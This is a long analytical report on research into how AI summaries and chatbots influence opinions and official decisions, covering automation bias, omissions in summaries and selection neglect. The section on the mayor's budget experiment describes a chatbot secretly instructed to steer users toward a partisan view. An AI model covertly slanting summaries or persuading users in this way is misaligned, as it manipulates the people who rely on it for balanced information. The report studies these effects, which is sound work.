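*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a department's normal use of AI than a request for a one-sided summary. The 1,912 American participants read about the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia summaries. Others read GPT-4o's default summaries, for which the researchers had told the model only to act as a historian and teacher. Two more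 groups read versions with a deliberately liberal or conservative slant. All the versions were factually accurate.

Participants then rated their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The average was 3.47 after Wikipedia and 3.57 after the default summaries (d = 0.14). It was 3.67 after the liberal version and 3.36 after the conservative version. The liberal version shifted the opinions of liberals, moderates and conservatives, while the conservative version had a clear effect only on conservatives.

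The result for the default summaries matters most for briefings because nobody had asked for a slant, but it is fragile. When Shu and colleagues looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summaries had no significant effect on any group, and a further statistical check gave moderate evidence that there was none. The comparison with Wikipedia shows that two accurate accounts of the same events can leave readers with slightly different opinions, but it can't show which account was fairer.

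In Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), Daniel Karell, the study's senior author, says the effects are modest but could compound for people who often use chatbots for facts. A minister whose briefings all pass through one model would be in that position. The experiment measured opinions only once, immediately after reading, so it cannot show whether the effects accumulate or fade.

### What readers say they would do

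An opinion about raw milk is some way from a decision to drink it or to restrict its sale. Xu and colleagues asked about all three. The table shows how far each kind of summary moved the average answer towards its own side, compared with no summary:

| Outcome, on a six-point scale | Benefit summary | Harm summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude, such as whether raw milk is good or bad | 0.38 | 0.40 |
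| Intention, such as whether to drink it | 0.15 (not significant) | 0.35 |
| Policy view, such as whether to restrict its sale | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.34 |

According to the paper's abstract, AI summaries shifted all three outcomes, but only the harm summaries clearly shifted intentions and policy views. The difference between the effects of the harm summaries and the positive ones could be due to chance, so the data don't quite show that only warnings change minds about policy. Moving the summary to the top of the page had no detectable effect on intentions or policy views.

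The most widely reported figure on AI summaries comes from a shopping experiment with 70 people. Alessa and colleagues state in their abstract that people are 32% more likely to purchase a product after reading an LLM's summary of a review than after reading the original. Participants, who didn't have to buy anything, said they would buy the product 84% of the time after reading the summary and 52% of the time after reading the original. That is a difference of 32 percentage points, which means they were about 60% more likely to choose the product after reading the summary. According to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy*, they chose between two makers of household goods such as kettles and video doorbells. They also said they would pay 4.5% more after reading the summary.

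The result does not apply to AI summaries in general, because the researchers picked cases in which the model had turned a negative or neutral review into a positive summary. In the preprint of the same study, Alessa and colleagues found such a change in only about 4% of review summaries. If the other summaries had no effect on sales, the average effect would be

0.04 × 32 ≈ 1.3 percentage points

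Even that may be too high. The most common change was from positive to neutral, in 6% to 21% of summaries depending on the model, and these summaries probably put buyers off. AI summaries could just as well reduce sales overall, so the experiment can't support Live Science's headline, *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*.

The experiment also had no summaries written by people. When a reviewer raised this about the framing results, Alessa and colleagues agreed that their study does not establish whether models are better or worse than human summarisers. A person's summary that turned a bad review into a good one would presumably lead to just as many purchases. The experiment does show that readers who see only the summary don't detect or discount such a reversal. For a department that produces 500 summaries a year, a 4% rate would mean 20 reversals, which could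 do more harm than slight changes of tone in the rest.

### Dividing a mayor's budget

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that comes closer to a policy decision. In it, 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, played the mayor of a city and divided its remaining funds between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Each then showed the plan to a chatbot, discussed it in at least three messages and submitted a final version. The chatbot was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the researchers had secretly instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral.

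Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and welfare's by 2.7, and gave that money to veterans (up 5.5 points) and public safety (up 3.0). On a $10 million budget, that would be about $840,000 moved away from services that Democrats usually favour. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0 and welfare by 3.4.

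These figures compare each group's first and final plans, and people may also change a plan after talking to a neutral chatbot. Compared with the neutral group, the Democrats' changes to education and veterans' services were statistically clear, as were the Republicans' to education and public safety, but the other changes were less certain. The estimates are also imprecise. The Democrats' average cut to education, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 2.4 to 9.0 points.

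The biased chatbots differed from the neutral one in what they emphasised, but their persuasion techniques were not noticeably different. The conservative chatbot talked about the safety of citizens and the sacrifices of veterans, while the liberal one talked about a fairer society and vulnerable residents. A slanted briefing would work in much the same way, by presenting some considerations to the reader and not others. But 48% of participants also asked the chatbot for its opinion on the budget, so the shifts partly reflect explicit advice, which people may follow for other reasons.

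A second task was closer to how a minister might use a chatbot when a new subject comes up. Participants had to form an opinion on obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. About 81% of their first messages just asked what the topic was. Opinions again moved towards the chatbot's side, often even when that was the other party's side. But on topics that liberals tend to support, the neutral chatbot moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction, and the liberal chatbot moved them no further. Like the finding about GPT-4o's default summaries, this shows that a model can influence people without being told to take a side.

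Fisher and colleagues found that about 54% of the people who talked to a biased chatbot recognised the bias, but found no sign that recognising it protected them. The evidence is weak, because the groups were small and participants judged the bias only after the conversation. People who said they knew more about AI than most were swayed somewhat less on a few measures. Even so, a department shouldn't assume that officials can safely read a summary just because they know it is slanted.

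GPT-3.5 Turbo was already old in 2024, and the hidden instructions made it much more partisan than an ordinary assistant. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what a supplier or an official could do on purpose than of what normally happens. It also measured the plans immediately, and the mayors had no voters to answer to.

### How far the results apply to officials

No published experiment appears to have altered a summary and then measured its effect on a real policy decision. The studies of summaries and biased chatbots tested members of the public. Officials differ from the public in ways that could make the effects on them smaller or larger.

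Officials usually know more about the subject, and knowledge seems to make people harder to sway. In *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), people received AI search results that favoured or opposed ranked-choice voting, a system in which voters rank the candidates. The slant strongly affected their attitudes, but had less effect on those who had come across the system before. Xu and colleagues likewise found that benefit summaries moved people less when they knew the topic. Harm summaries moved people about equally whether or not they knew it, so an exaggerated warning might mislead an expert as easily as a novice.

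Expertise should protect officials better against false statements in a summary than against omissions, because knowing a subject is different from knowing what is in the record. An official who has worked on ferries for twenty years will quickly spot a false claim about tides, but can't know from experience that a driver on a small island wrote in about dialysis last month.

It is less clear whether sceptics of AI are harder to influence. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, summaries generally had more effect on people who trusted AI. In *AI-Supported Information Seeking*, people who already trusted AI were less influenced by a slant, while those who believed machines are objective were more influenced. The two studies covered different topics and may have measured different kinds of trust.

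Participants in Xu and colleagues' experiment took a median of about four and a half minutes to finish the whole study, including the questions afterwards, so they did not read carefully. A minister with a box of papers to finish may read no more carefully. The participants could also see, on the same page as the summary, results that contradicted it. A minister usually sees only the summary, so the same slant could have a larger effect.

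Advisers and accountability should reduce the effect, but only under certain conditions. An adviser who has read the letters can tell the minister about the dialysis patients, but advisers who have all read the same summary will agree with each other and add nothing. Accountability gives officials a reason to check, and research on judges suggests that this sometimes works. Thomson Reuters' *Invisible judgments* describes a study of 167 US federal magistrate judges in which anchoring and framing influenced decisions in ways that could produce errors. It also mentions some evidence that judges can compensate for a bias if they know about it and want to correct it, but an official can't correct for a missing warning without knowing that it is missing.

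Other research on decision-makers covers related problems. Kreps and Kriner (2023) found that legislators largely cannot tell machine-written messages from human ones, according to the Social Science Research Council. This finding concerns the letters an office receives rather than summaries of them. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports that AI advice reduced some biases among 3,793 British and American adults, though the effect depended on the bias and on how the tool presented the advice.

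Even if officials' views moved as much as the public's, the number of changed decisions would depend on how close those decisions were. Imagine 100 officials whose support for a scheme follows a bell curve, and who approve it if their support is above a cut-off. If the cut-off is at the average, 50 approve. A shift of 0.25 standard deviations (d = 0.25), the size of the effect on attitudes in Xu and colleagues' experiment, raises that to 60. If the cut-off is two standard deviations above the average, the same shift raises approvals only from about 2 to 4. A slanted summary is therefore likely to change the most decisions when the arguments are finely balanced, which is also when a minister most needs the briefing.

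The largest trial with real decisions, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), randomly assigned 1,559 judges in 118 Pakistani courts to three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, an AI assistant built for those courts, and training in its use. The second received AI and general training on technology and law, and the third received only the general training. Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 residents and had 2.26 million cases pending at the end of 2024, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*.

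Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) reports that resolved cases rose by 6.3% in the median district after 487 judges had completed the programme, and that appeal rates fell slightly. This is encouraging for AI in public decisions, but Mehmood and colleagues varied only who had access to the tool and the training. They did not vary what the tool included or left out, so the trial cannot show how omitting a precedent or understating evidence would have affected a ruling.

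A fall in appeals is reasonable evidence that faster decisions were not much worse, because the parties to a case know what evidence they submitted and can appeal if the judge overlooks it. The same measure would work poorly for a consultation, because Reid never sees the minister's briefing and can't tell whether it reflects what she wrote.

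## How far officials rely on machine advice

Officials can misuse a machine's advice by following it when it is wrong (the plainest form of *automation bias*), ignoring it when it is right (*under-reliance*), or following it more readily when it fits what they already believe (*selective adherence*). Experiments have found all three, sometimes in the same people. How well people use the advice seems to depend a great deal on whether they can check it against something they know or can see.

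### Choosing which teacher to dismiss

*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, where ordinary citizens can sit on school boards. Participants played board members deciding which of three new teachers would lose her job. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance. Half the participants read that an algorithm had produced the score, and the other half read that consultants had. All were told that the scores were 95% accurate.

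The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so anyone who dismissed her was following the score against the other evidence. The table shows how many people did this.

| Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from consultants |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Citizens followed the algorithm about as often as they followed the consultants, and civil servants followed the algorithm less often than the consultants. In every group, most people dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation. These results don't suggest that Dutch officials defer to a number because a computer produced it.

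The test compares trust in an algorithm with trust in a human expert, so officials who trusted both too much would show no automation bias. Some of the apparent independence from the score may also have been under-reliance, because people who believed the score was 95% accurate had a good reason to follow it.

The second experiment also tested selective adherence. For some participants, the teacher with the lowest score had the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, who often face negative stereotypes. Among participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% dismissed her, compared with 8.6% when she had a typical Dutch surname. The evidence for this gap is fairly weak, because it is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The gap was larger when the score came from consultants (12.9% against 6.2%)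 than when it came from an algorithm (11.6% against 10.6%), though this difference could be due to chance. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that algorithms make this prejudice worse.

Among the civil servants the pattern reversed. Only 5.0% dismissed the teacher when she was called El Amrani, compared with 8.3% when she had a typical Dutch name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc surveyed them in February 2021, a few weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk, and had wrongly accused many families of fraud, most of them with dual nationality. A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm.

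The researchers think the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination and to faulty algorithms. This is supported by the finding that the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies use algorithms followed the algorithm about as often as the consultants (6.9% and 8.8%, a difference that could be due to chance). But civil servants may also have wanted to appear unprejudiced, especially because the invitation came from a panel linked to the government. The experiment cannot separate these explanations or show how long such alertness lasts.

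The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a reason not to rely on human review. Tax officials checked the flagged applications by hand, and the data protection authority found that their investigations were discriminatory too.

### Following bad suggestions and ignoring good ones

The Dutch participants could check the score against a written evaluation. People who must rely on their own memory of complicated rules do much worse. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food assistance. The caseworkers don't decide applications, but they have to know many of the rules that officials apply. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions, such as whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment.

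A control group of 31 caseworkers worked unaided and got 49% of the questions right. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had chosen these suggestions in advance so that their accuracy ranged from 53% to 100%, depending on the caseworker's group.

On average, the suggestions raised caseworkers' accuracy by 21 percentage points. The best chatbots raised it by 27 points, to about 76%, but caseworkers who copied every suggestion from them would have scored at least 96%. Once a chatbot was right about 80% of the time, making it more accurate helped caseworkers less and less, which Gosciak and colleagues call an "AI underreliance plateau". Even with a chatbot that was always right, caseworkers answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly.

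Yet the caseworkers also accepted many wrong suggestions. On the 35 questions for which some people saw a wrong suggestion, caseworkers got 38% right unaided, 73% with a correct suggestion and 20% with a wrong one. Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, which at least three-quarters of the control group had answered correctly. A wrong suggestion cut accuracy on these by about two-thirds, so most caseworkers who saw one answered incorrectly. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

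An average score can hide this damage. If a chatbot is right on a share *a* of those 35 questions, the caseworkers' expected accuracy is

0.73a + 0.20(1 − a) = 0.20 + 0.53a

This exceeds the unaided 38% whenever *a* is more than 0.18/0.53, or about 0.34. On these mostly hard questions, a chatbot that was wrong 60% of the time would still raise the average, while misleading staff on the few questions they could have answered themselves. (The formula assumes that people respond to a suggestion in the same way however good the chatbot is.)

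Caseworkers studied by Gosciak and colleagues said they followed about 70% of a chatbot's suggestions, and their rate of agreement did not vary significantly with its quality. Their estimates of its accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). People who accept a fairly fixed share of suggestions will reject many good ones from a good chatbot and accept many bad ones from a bad chatbot. Telling them to trust it more or less would reduce one kind of error and increase the other. They need a way to tell which suggestions are right. The researchers propose providing exact quotations from policy documents and are testing whether these improve accuracy.

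Real caseworkers may do somewhat better, because the researchers asked participants not to look anything up. But caseworkers might have to spend time getting a useful answer from a real chatbot, whereas the experiment gave participants one automatically.

### Whether expertise protects people

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that some of the results conflict because the experiments used different kinds of participants. Five of the experiments it reviews found automation bias among paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and little knowledge of it. In seven others, experts did work that matched their real jobs. Three of these found much weaker evidence of automation bias, and four found none.

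This is encouraging for governments, but the experiments differed in other ways too, and the Los Angeles caseworkers are a counterexample. They cared about the subject and had four years' experience on average, but only 4% said they were very familiar with the material in the questions. More experienced caseworkers did only slightly better. People who know their job evidently may not know the answer to a particular question, and this will often be true of civil servants who change departments every few years.

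Officers in training show a clearer advantage over the public in resisting wrong AI advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young, university-educated members of the public from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. In trials where the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

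The cadets also considered the adviser's likely quality. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when they read that it was still being tested. For the public, the two rates were almost the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training explains the difference, but acknowledge that they have not proved it. The cadets took part in 2025 and the public in 2022, and AI became much more familiar in between. West Point students probably also differed from other students before their training began.

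The paper's result on under-reliance is less secure. It reports that cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials, and concludes that training had not made cadets readier to accept good advice. The paper says that these trials were ones in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But with 702 people, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four out of nine conditions, one would expect

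702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560

trials with AI advice in total, and the paper counts 1,592. It therefore seems to have included trials in which people already agreed with the AI. Someone who was right, received correct advice and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected it.

### Time pressure and effort

Even experienced specialists rely on a machine's estimate, and they rely on it more when they are short of time. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task while seeing an AI's estimate. For half of the images, they had to answer within ten seconds.

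| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Weight on the expert's own first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Share of AI-aided estimates in which wrong AI advice overturned a correct first answer | 7% | 7% |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |

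The AI made the experts more accurate on average, and it helped most when they were in a hurry. It also had a strong anchoring effect. Over all the images, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 in the final answer, almost as much as the expert's own first estimate (0.55). To see what this means, take an expert who first says 20% and then sees an AI estimate of 40%. Moving 44% of the way towards the AI gives

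20 + 0.44 × (40 − 20) = 28.8%

This study counted an answer as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true share of tumour cells. A common kind of DNA test needs a share of at least 25%. If the true share is 20%, this expert has gone from a correct answer to a wrong one.

Such reversals made up 38 of the 560 AI-aided estimates, while the AI corrected a wrong first answer in 29. It brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth on average but moved slightly more of them to the wrong side of the line than to the right side. A briefing could similarly improve an official's general picture of a scheme but lead them to the wrong choice when a decision is close.

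Giving an adviser nearly half the weight is reasonable if the adviser is about as good as you are. But the experts still moved towards the AI's estimate when it was poor, although less far. Wrong reversals were no more frequent under time pressure, but they led to larger errors. This result is tentative because there were only 19 reversals in each condition. Some of them might also have happened without the AI, because people do not always judge the same image the same way twice. The study had no group that repeated the task unaided, so it could not rule this out.

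Experts with more years in the job relied less on the AI, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided answers. But experts who were more confident while using the AI relied on it more. Average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 on a five-point scale when the AI was present. So a minister who asks whether an official is confident in an AI-assisted briefing may learn little about how carefully the official checked it.

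Even a little extra work discourages people from correcting a machine. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions that supposedly came from an AI. Participants had to say whether the figure was correct. Half of them also had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one, and this group made fewer corrections and missed more errors than the other half.

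*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites this experiment as evidence that people's preference for mental shortcuts contributes to automation bias. It does not mention that the group with the extra work was no less accurate overall (68%, against 66% in the other group). People who had to supply a figure also rejected fewer correct suggestions. The extra work made them more willing to accept any suggestion, right or wrong. The same may be true of the officials who review Consult's labels.

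Whether participants caught an error depended much more on the type of error than on the extra work. They caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31% of figures that broke the rules for a valid answer, even though those rules were at the bottom of every screen. This suggests that officials reading a briefing will correct a misquoted percentage more reliably than a claim that misstates what the evidence measures.

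People who were sceptical of AI were more accurate, because they missed fewer errors, though they also rejected more correct figures. A bonus of 75 pence for the top tenth of performers made no difference, but with so little at stake, this is weak evidence about officials who could lose their jobs over a mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability among the things that seem to affect how strong automation bias is.

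### When the machine corrects the person

Human judgement has faults that a machine's advice can reduce. In the Behavioural Insights Team's experiment with British and American adults, some participants had to send at least one message to a chatbot before they answered each question. The chatbot reduced three well-known biases:

- *Sunk costs.* Participants had booked a hotel room for a club's meeting and were then offered a better room free of charge. Paying £300 in advance instead of £30 raised the share who stuck with the hotel by 29 percentage points without the chatbot and 16 points with it.
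- *Outcome bias.* A taxi driver took the more reliable of two routes to the airport. When an unlucky delay made the passenger miss a flight, the share who would take the worse route next time was 32 points higher than when the journey went well. With the chatbot, the difference was 10 points.
- *Anchoring.* People guessed how many babies are born in the United States each day, after a question that mentioned either 100 or 50,000. The larger number raised the median guess by about 24,000 without the chatbot and 2,000 with it.

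The sunk-cost result is the most useful for government, where people often cite money already spent as a reason to continue a failing project. The anchoring result is weaker than it looks, because the chatbot could simply have told people roughly how many babies are born.

The chatbot made a fourth bias worse. Shops sometimes add a poor offer to make a similar, expensive one look attractive. When asked about magazine subscriptions, the chatbot identified this trick but could still recommend the expensive offer.

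The benefits disappeared when participants had to decide without the chatbot, so it had not taught them to reason better. Only 70% of the people who had to use it finished the survey, compared with 94% of those who worked alone, and those who finished may have been more patient. Still, a second opinion from a chatbot is probably worth having for an official who has all the facts but tends to misjudge them.

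### A tool that staff liked

Officials' opinions of a tool are a poor guide to whether it helps them. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI tool with eight officials who decide unemployment benefit claims in Colorado. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, the official sends them follow-up questions. The tool suggested topics and drafted the questions, which the official edited. The officials used the tool in some weeks but not others, and produced 788 drafts on past claims.

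All eight participants rated the tool useful. Six said they would use it regularly and two said sometimes. But it saved an average of only four seconds per draft, which could easily be due to chance. Reviewers who did not know which drafts were written with the tool showed no clear preference for them. On complicated claims, the time spent editing cancelled out the time saved on writing.

Officials can use a tool sensibly and still not benefit from it. These officials usually edited the tool's drafts, sending them unchanged 22% of the time and discarding them almost entirely only 1% of the time. Reviewers strongly preferred the edited drafts to the tool's own.

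Comparing the tool only with past practice would have made it look successful. Reviewers preferred its unedited drafts to questions officials had sent in the past by 54% to 31%. But they also preferred the questions that officials in the trial wrote without the tool to the old ones, by 56% to 26%. These officials may have been better than average, or taken more care because they were in a trial, and they had no backlog to clear. Many claims for government AI tools rest on comparisons with past practice or on users' impressions, such as the time savings that three users of Parlex reported.

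The trial was small, and the tool ran on a modest model because claimants' data could not leave the state's own systems. The tool may also help weaker staff. Two officials said it often suggested topics they would have missed, and it brought their questions, which were otherwise worse than their colleagues', to about the same standard. Two people are too few to establish this, but new staff hired during a surge in claims might benefit more than the experienced officials who took part.

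### Advice and summaries

These results may not apply to summaries, because the participants could compare the machine's output with the evidence itself, even if they sometimes did it badly. The pathologists had the image, the cadets had the aircraft and the Colorado officials had the claim.

A summary replaces the evidence an official would otherwise read. Suppose a program recommends approving the ferry timetable. An official who has read Anna Reid's letter about her dialysis patients can cite it and reject the recommendation. If the program instead summarises the letters and omits hers, the official may weigh the summary carefully and independently decide to approve the timetable. An experiment that counted how often officials overrule a machine would not detect this problem, because the program made no recommendation.

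An AI output is advice to a reader who can check it against the source, but evidence to a reader who sees only the output. If Consult wrongly labels Reid's letter "supports the timetable", a reviewer who has the letter open can correct the label. The minister sees only that 78% of responses support the timetable, so can't tell that a letter was mislabelled.

The Dutch experiments also show how much people rely on the description they are given. Among the civil servants who saw an algorithm's score, 89% dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation. That evaluation, a short summary by a personnel officer, gave participants a reason to overrule the score, but they had no basis for overruling the summary. If a language model had written the summary and left out an excellent lesson, participants who distrusted algorithmic scores would still not have known about the lesson.

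Research on automation covers omissions mostly as missing alarms. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, studies of aviation and monitoring have found that people overlook problems when an automated system fails to flag them. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) applies this to medicine and argues that a clinician who trusts an AI will not independently find what it has left out. That prediction is reasonable, but it is based on earlier work on automation, not on a test of summaries. Kahn and colleagues could not test omissions because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. The problem may be worse with summaries, since a pilot whose warning light stays off can still check the other instruments, while a minister may have only the summary.

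Distrust of AI made people more accurate in the emissions experiment, but it offers limited protection here. If the summary omits Reid's warning, an official inclined to approve the timetable will still approve it, whether or not they trust the summary to be complete. Distrust changes the decision only for an official who was already worried enough to stop the timetable and would otherwise have been reassured by seeing no warning in the summary.

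## Why readers rarely notice what is missing

A briefing could summarise the ferry consultation in the same sentence whether or not Anna Reid wrote in about her dialysis patients: most respondents support the timetable, and some have concerns about winter sailings. Even a minister who reads that sentence carefully cannot tell from it whether she replied.

The number of records that fit one summary can be enormous. Suppose that people could raise 20 different points about the timetable, and that an accurate summary reports five. Those five were in the record, but each of the other 15 may or may not have been, which leaves

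2^15 = 32,768

possible records. In one of them nobody said anything else, and in another respondents made all 15 other points. An experienced minister can guess which records are likely, but only from general knowledge of ferries.

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) turns this argument into a measurement. It replaces a fact in the source with a plausible alternative and calculates how much less likely a model then rates the same summary. The likelihood should fall noticeably if the summary includes the fact, and change less if it doesn't. Changing "dialysis" to "shopping" in Reid's letter, for example, doesn't affect how well the sentence about winter sailings fits.

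### What a fact-check covers

An official who fact-checks a briefing checks each statement against the record. This tests precision, the share of the briefing's statements that are correct, but not recall, the share of the record's points that the briefing includes. If the record contains 20 points and the briefing reports four of them correctly, precision is 4/4 = 1 and recall is 4/20 = 0.2. Deleting one of the four lowers recall to 0.15 but leaves precision at 1, so the shorter briefing passes the same check.

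Checking a briefing for omissions also takes far more work than checking its statements. Ten statements need ten searches, but someone looking for gaps has to start from the 50,000 responses and decide which of them matter. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty with summaries of patients' medical records, where the checker has no fixed set of claims to verify. It cites a review of 147 AI-written summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and only 5 hallucinations. But another review, of GPT-4's summaries of emergency visits, found omissions in 47% of summaries and hallucinations in 42%.

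AI systems that check other software's output are much worse at detecting omissions than additions or alterations. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) took accurate notes of medical consultations and made a flawed copy of each by removing, adding or altering a fact. An AI checker then scored both versions against the transcript. Depending on the checker's design, it gave the flawed note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when one had been removed. Guessing would achieve 50%. The lead author works for Composo, an AI evaluation firm, but an independent benchmark called AbsenceBench had already found a similar gap. The models it tested were much worse at spotting deletions than insertions, even with the original and edited documents side by side.

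Fox and colleagues think a model asked "is anything missing?" has nothing to check, because an omission leaves no text to point at. The checkers did better, though still not well, when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note.

People may not share this weakness. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing notes caught omissions about as often as outright errors. But physicians know what a medical note should contain, such as allergies and current drugs, and will look for it, while no such list exists for a consultation on a ferry timetable.

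Comparing an AI summary with one written by a person helps readers notice omissions only if the person's summary is complete. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinicians' notes from two public collections and found that every one differed from its transcript in a way that mattered. In the larger collection, 56% of the discrepancies were missing facts. The standard was strict, since a good short note leaves many things out on purpose.

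### Averaging what is visible

Readers could allow for gaps they cannot see, if they know how a summary was made. Somebody who knows that an office passes on only good news can discount the good news. Economists use the term *selection neglect* for the failure to do this, which means treating the information one was shown as if it were a fair sample of all there is. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, tested for it in a laboratory at the University of Bonn. Each task worked like this:

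1. A computer draws six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. The participant has to estimate their average and earns more for a closer estimate.
2. The participant sees one of the six numbers and guesses whether the average is above or below 100.
3. The computer shows all the remaining numbers on the side of 100 that the participant guessed. If there are fewer than three, it adds numbers from the other side to make three.
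4. The participant estimates the average.

Participants knew all these rules and had to answer questions about them correctly before they could start.

Say that the first number is 110, so the participant guesses "above 100". The other five are 130, 150, 110, 50 and 70. The computer shows the first three of these and withholds the 50 and the 70. The participant can work out that two numbers are missing and that both are below 100, so each must be 50, 70 or 90, which is 70 on average. The possible answers are:

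average of the visible numbers: (110 + 130 + 150 + 110) / 4 = 125

allowing for two unseen low numbers: (500 + 70 + 70) / 6 ≈ 107

true average: (500 + 50 + 70) / 6 ≈ 103

The best available answer is 107, and somebody who forgets the missing numbers says 125.

In one of the experiment's tasks, the visible numbers averaged 130 and the true average was 110. The median estimate was 120. A control group had the same information but saw a 70 on the screen in place of each withheld number, and its median estimate was exactly 110. The two groups differed only in whether they had to remember the missing numbers themselves.

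Enke measured neglect on a scale where 0 means fully allowing for the unseen numbers and 1 means ignoring them. Participants averaged about 0.5, but few consistently made half the needed adjustment. Of 224 people in three versions of the experiment, about a third came close to the correct method, and 51 ignored the unseen numbers completely or almost completely. The others varied from task to task or fell in between.

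Most people who ignored the missing numbers could probably have done the calculation, since almost 80% of participants gave the right answer when asked directly for the average of numbers that were all below 100. The missing numbers seem not to have come to mind. In another version, the computer withheld numbers at random, so there was no bias to correct, and many participants still averaged only what they saw.

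Harder arithmetic made the neglect worse. In two further versions, any number withheld from participants who had guessed "above 100" was a 70, so allowing for it was equally easy in both. The numbers above 100 were all 130 in the simple version and 104, 114, 128, 136, 148 and 150 in the complex one. Neglect was 0.2 to 0.3 points higher in the complex version, and participants spent longer on it. The effort of working with the visible numbers apparently distracted them from the withheld ones. A minister trying to understand six pages of passenger figures may be less likely to wonder about the letters than one reading a single paragraph.

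Reminding participants, in the instructions and on the screen, to pay attention to the numbers they were not shown reduced average neglect from 0.5 to 0.3 and median neglect from 0.5 to 0.1. Enke puts the overall reduction at about half. A list of what a summary left out would give readers more information than a reminder.

### When nobody knows the rule

Enke's participants knew how many numbers were missing and why, but a minister knows neither. In *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022) tested what happens when the rule for what is shown is unclear. Each of their 186 participants, students in Valencia, had a virtual urn of 100 balls. Either 10, 40 or 60 were red, with equal probability, and the rest were blue. In each of ten rounds, the computer drew five balls and put them back. It showed the participant every red ball drawn but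 only one in ten of the blue ones, and the participant guessed how many balls in the urn were red.

| What participants knew | Guesses of 60 red balls | Participants who won the prize for a correct guess |
|---|---|---|
| The exact rule | 31% | 55% |
| That they would not see every ball | 53% | 47% |
| Nothing about missing balls | 57% | 39% |

The correct answer was 60 in about a third of cases, so people who knew the rule did not overestimate the number of red balls. They had an easier task than Enke's participants because every unseen ball had to be blue. Participants who knew only that some balls were missing did nearly as badly as those who knew nothing.

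They were also just as confident as the people who knew the rule, and their confidence rose over the ten rounds. By then many had seen almost nothing but red balls, which should have made them suspicious because they knew that no urn contained more than 60. López-Pérez and colleagues conclude that warning people that a sample might be biased is not enough.

Suppose that a briefing tool passes on every supportive letter and one in ten objections, and that 40% of letters support the timetable. The share of support among the letters that get through is

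0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 87%

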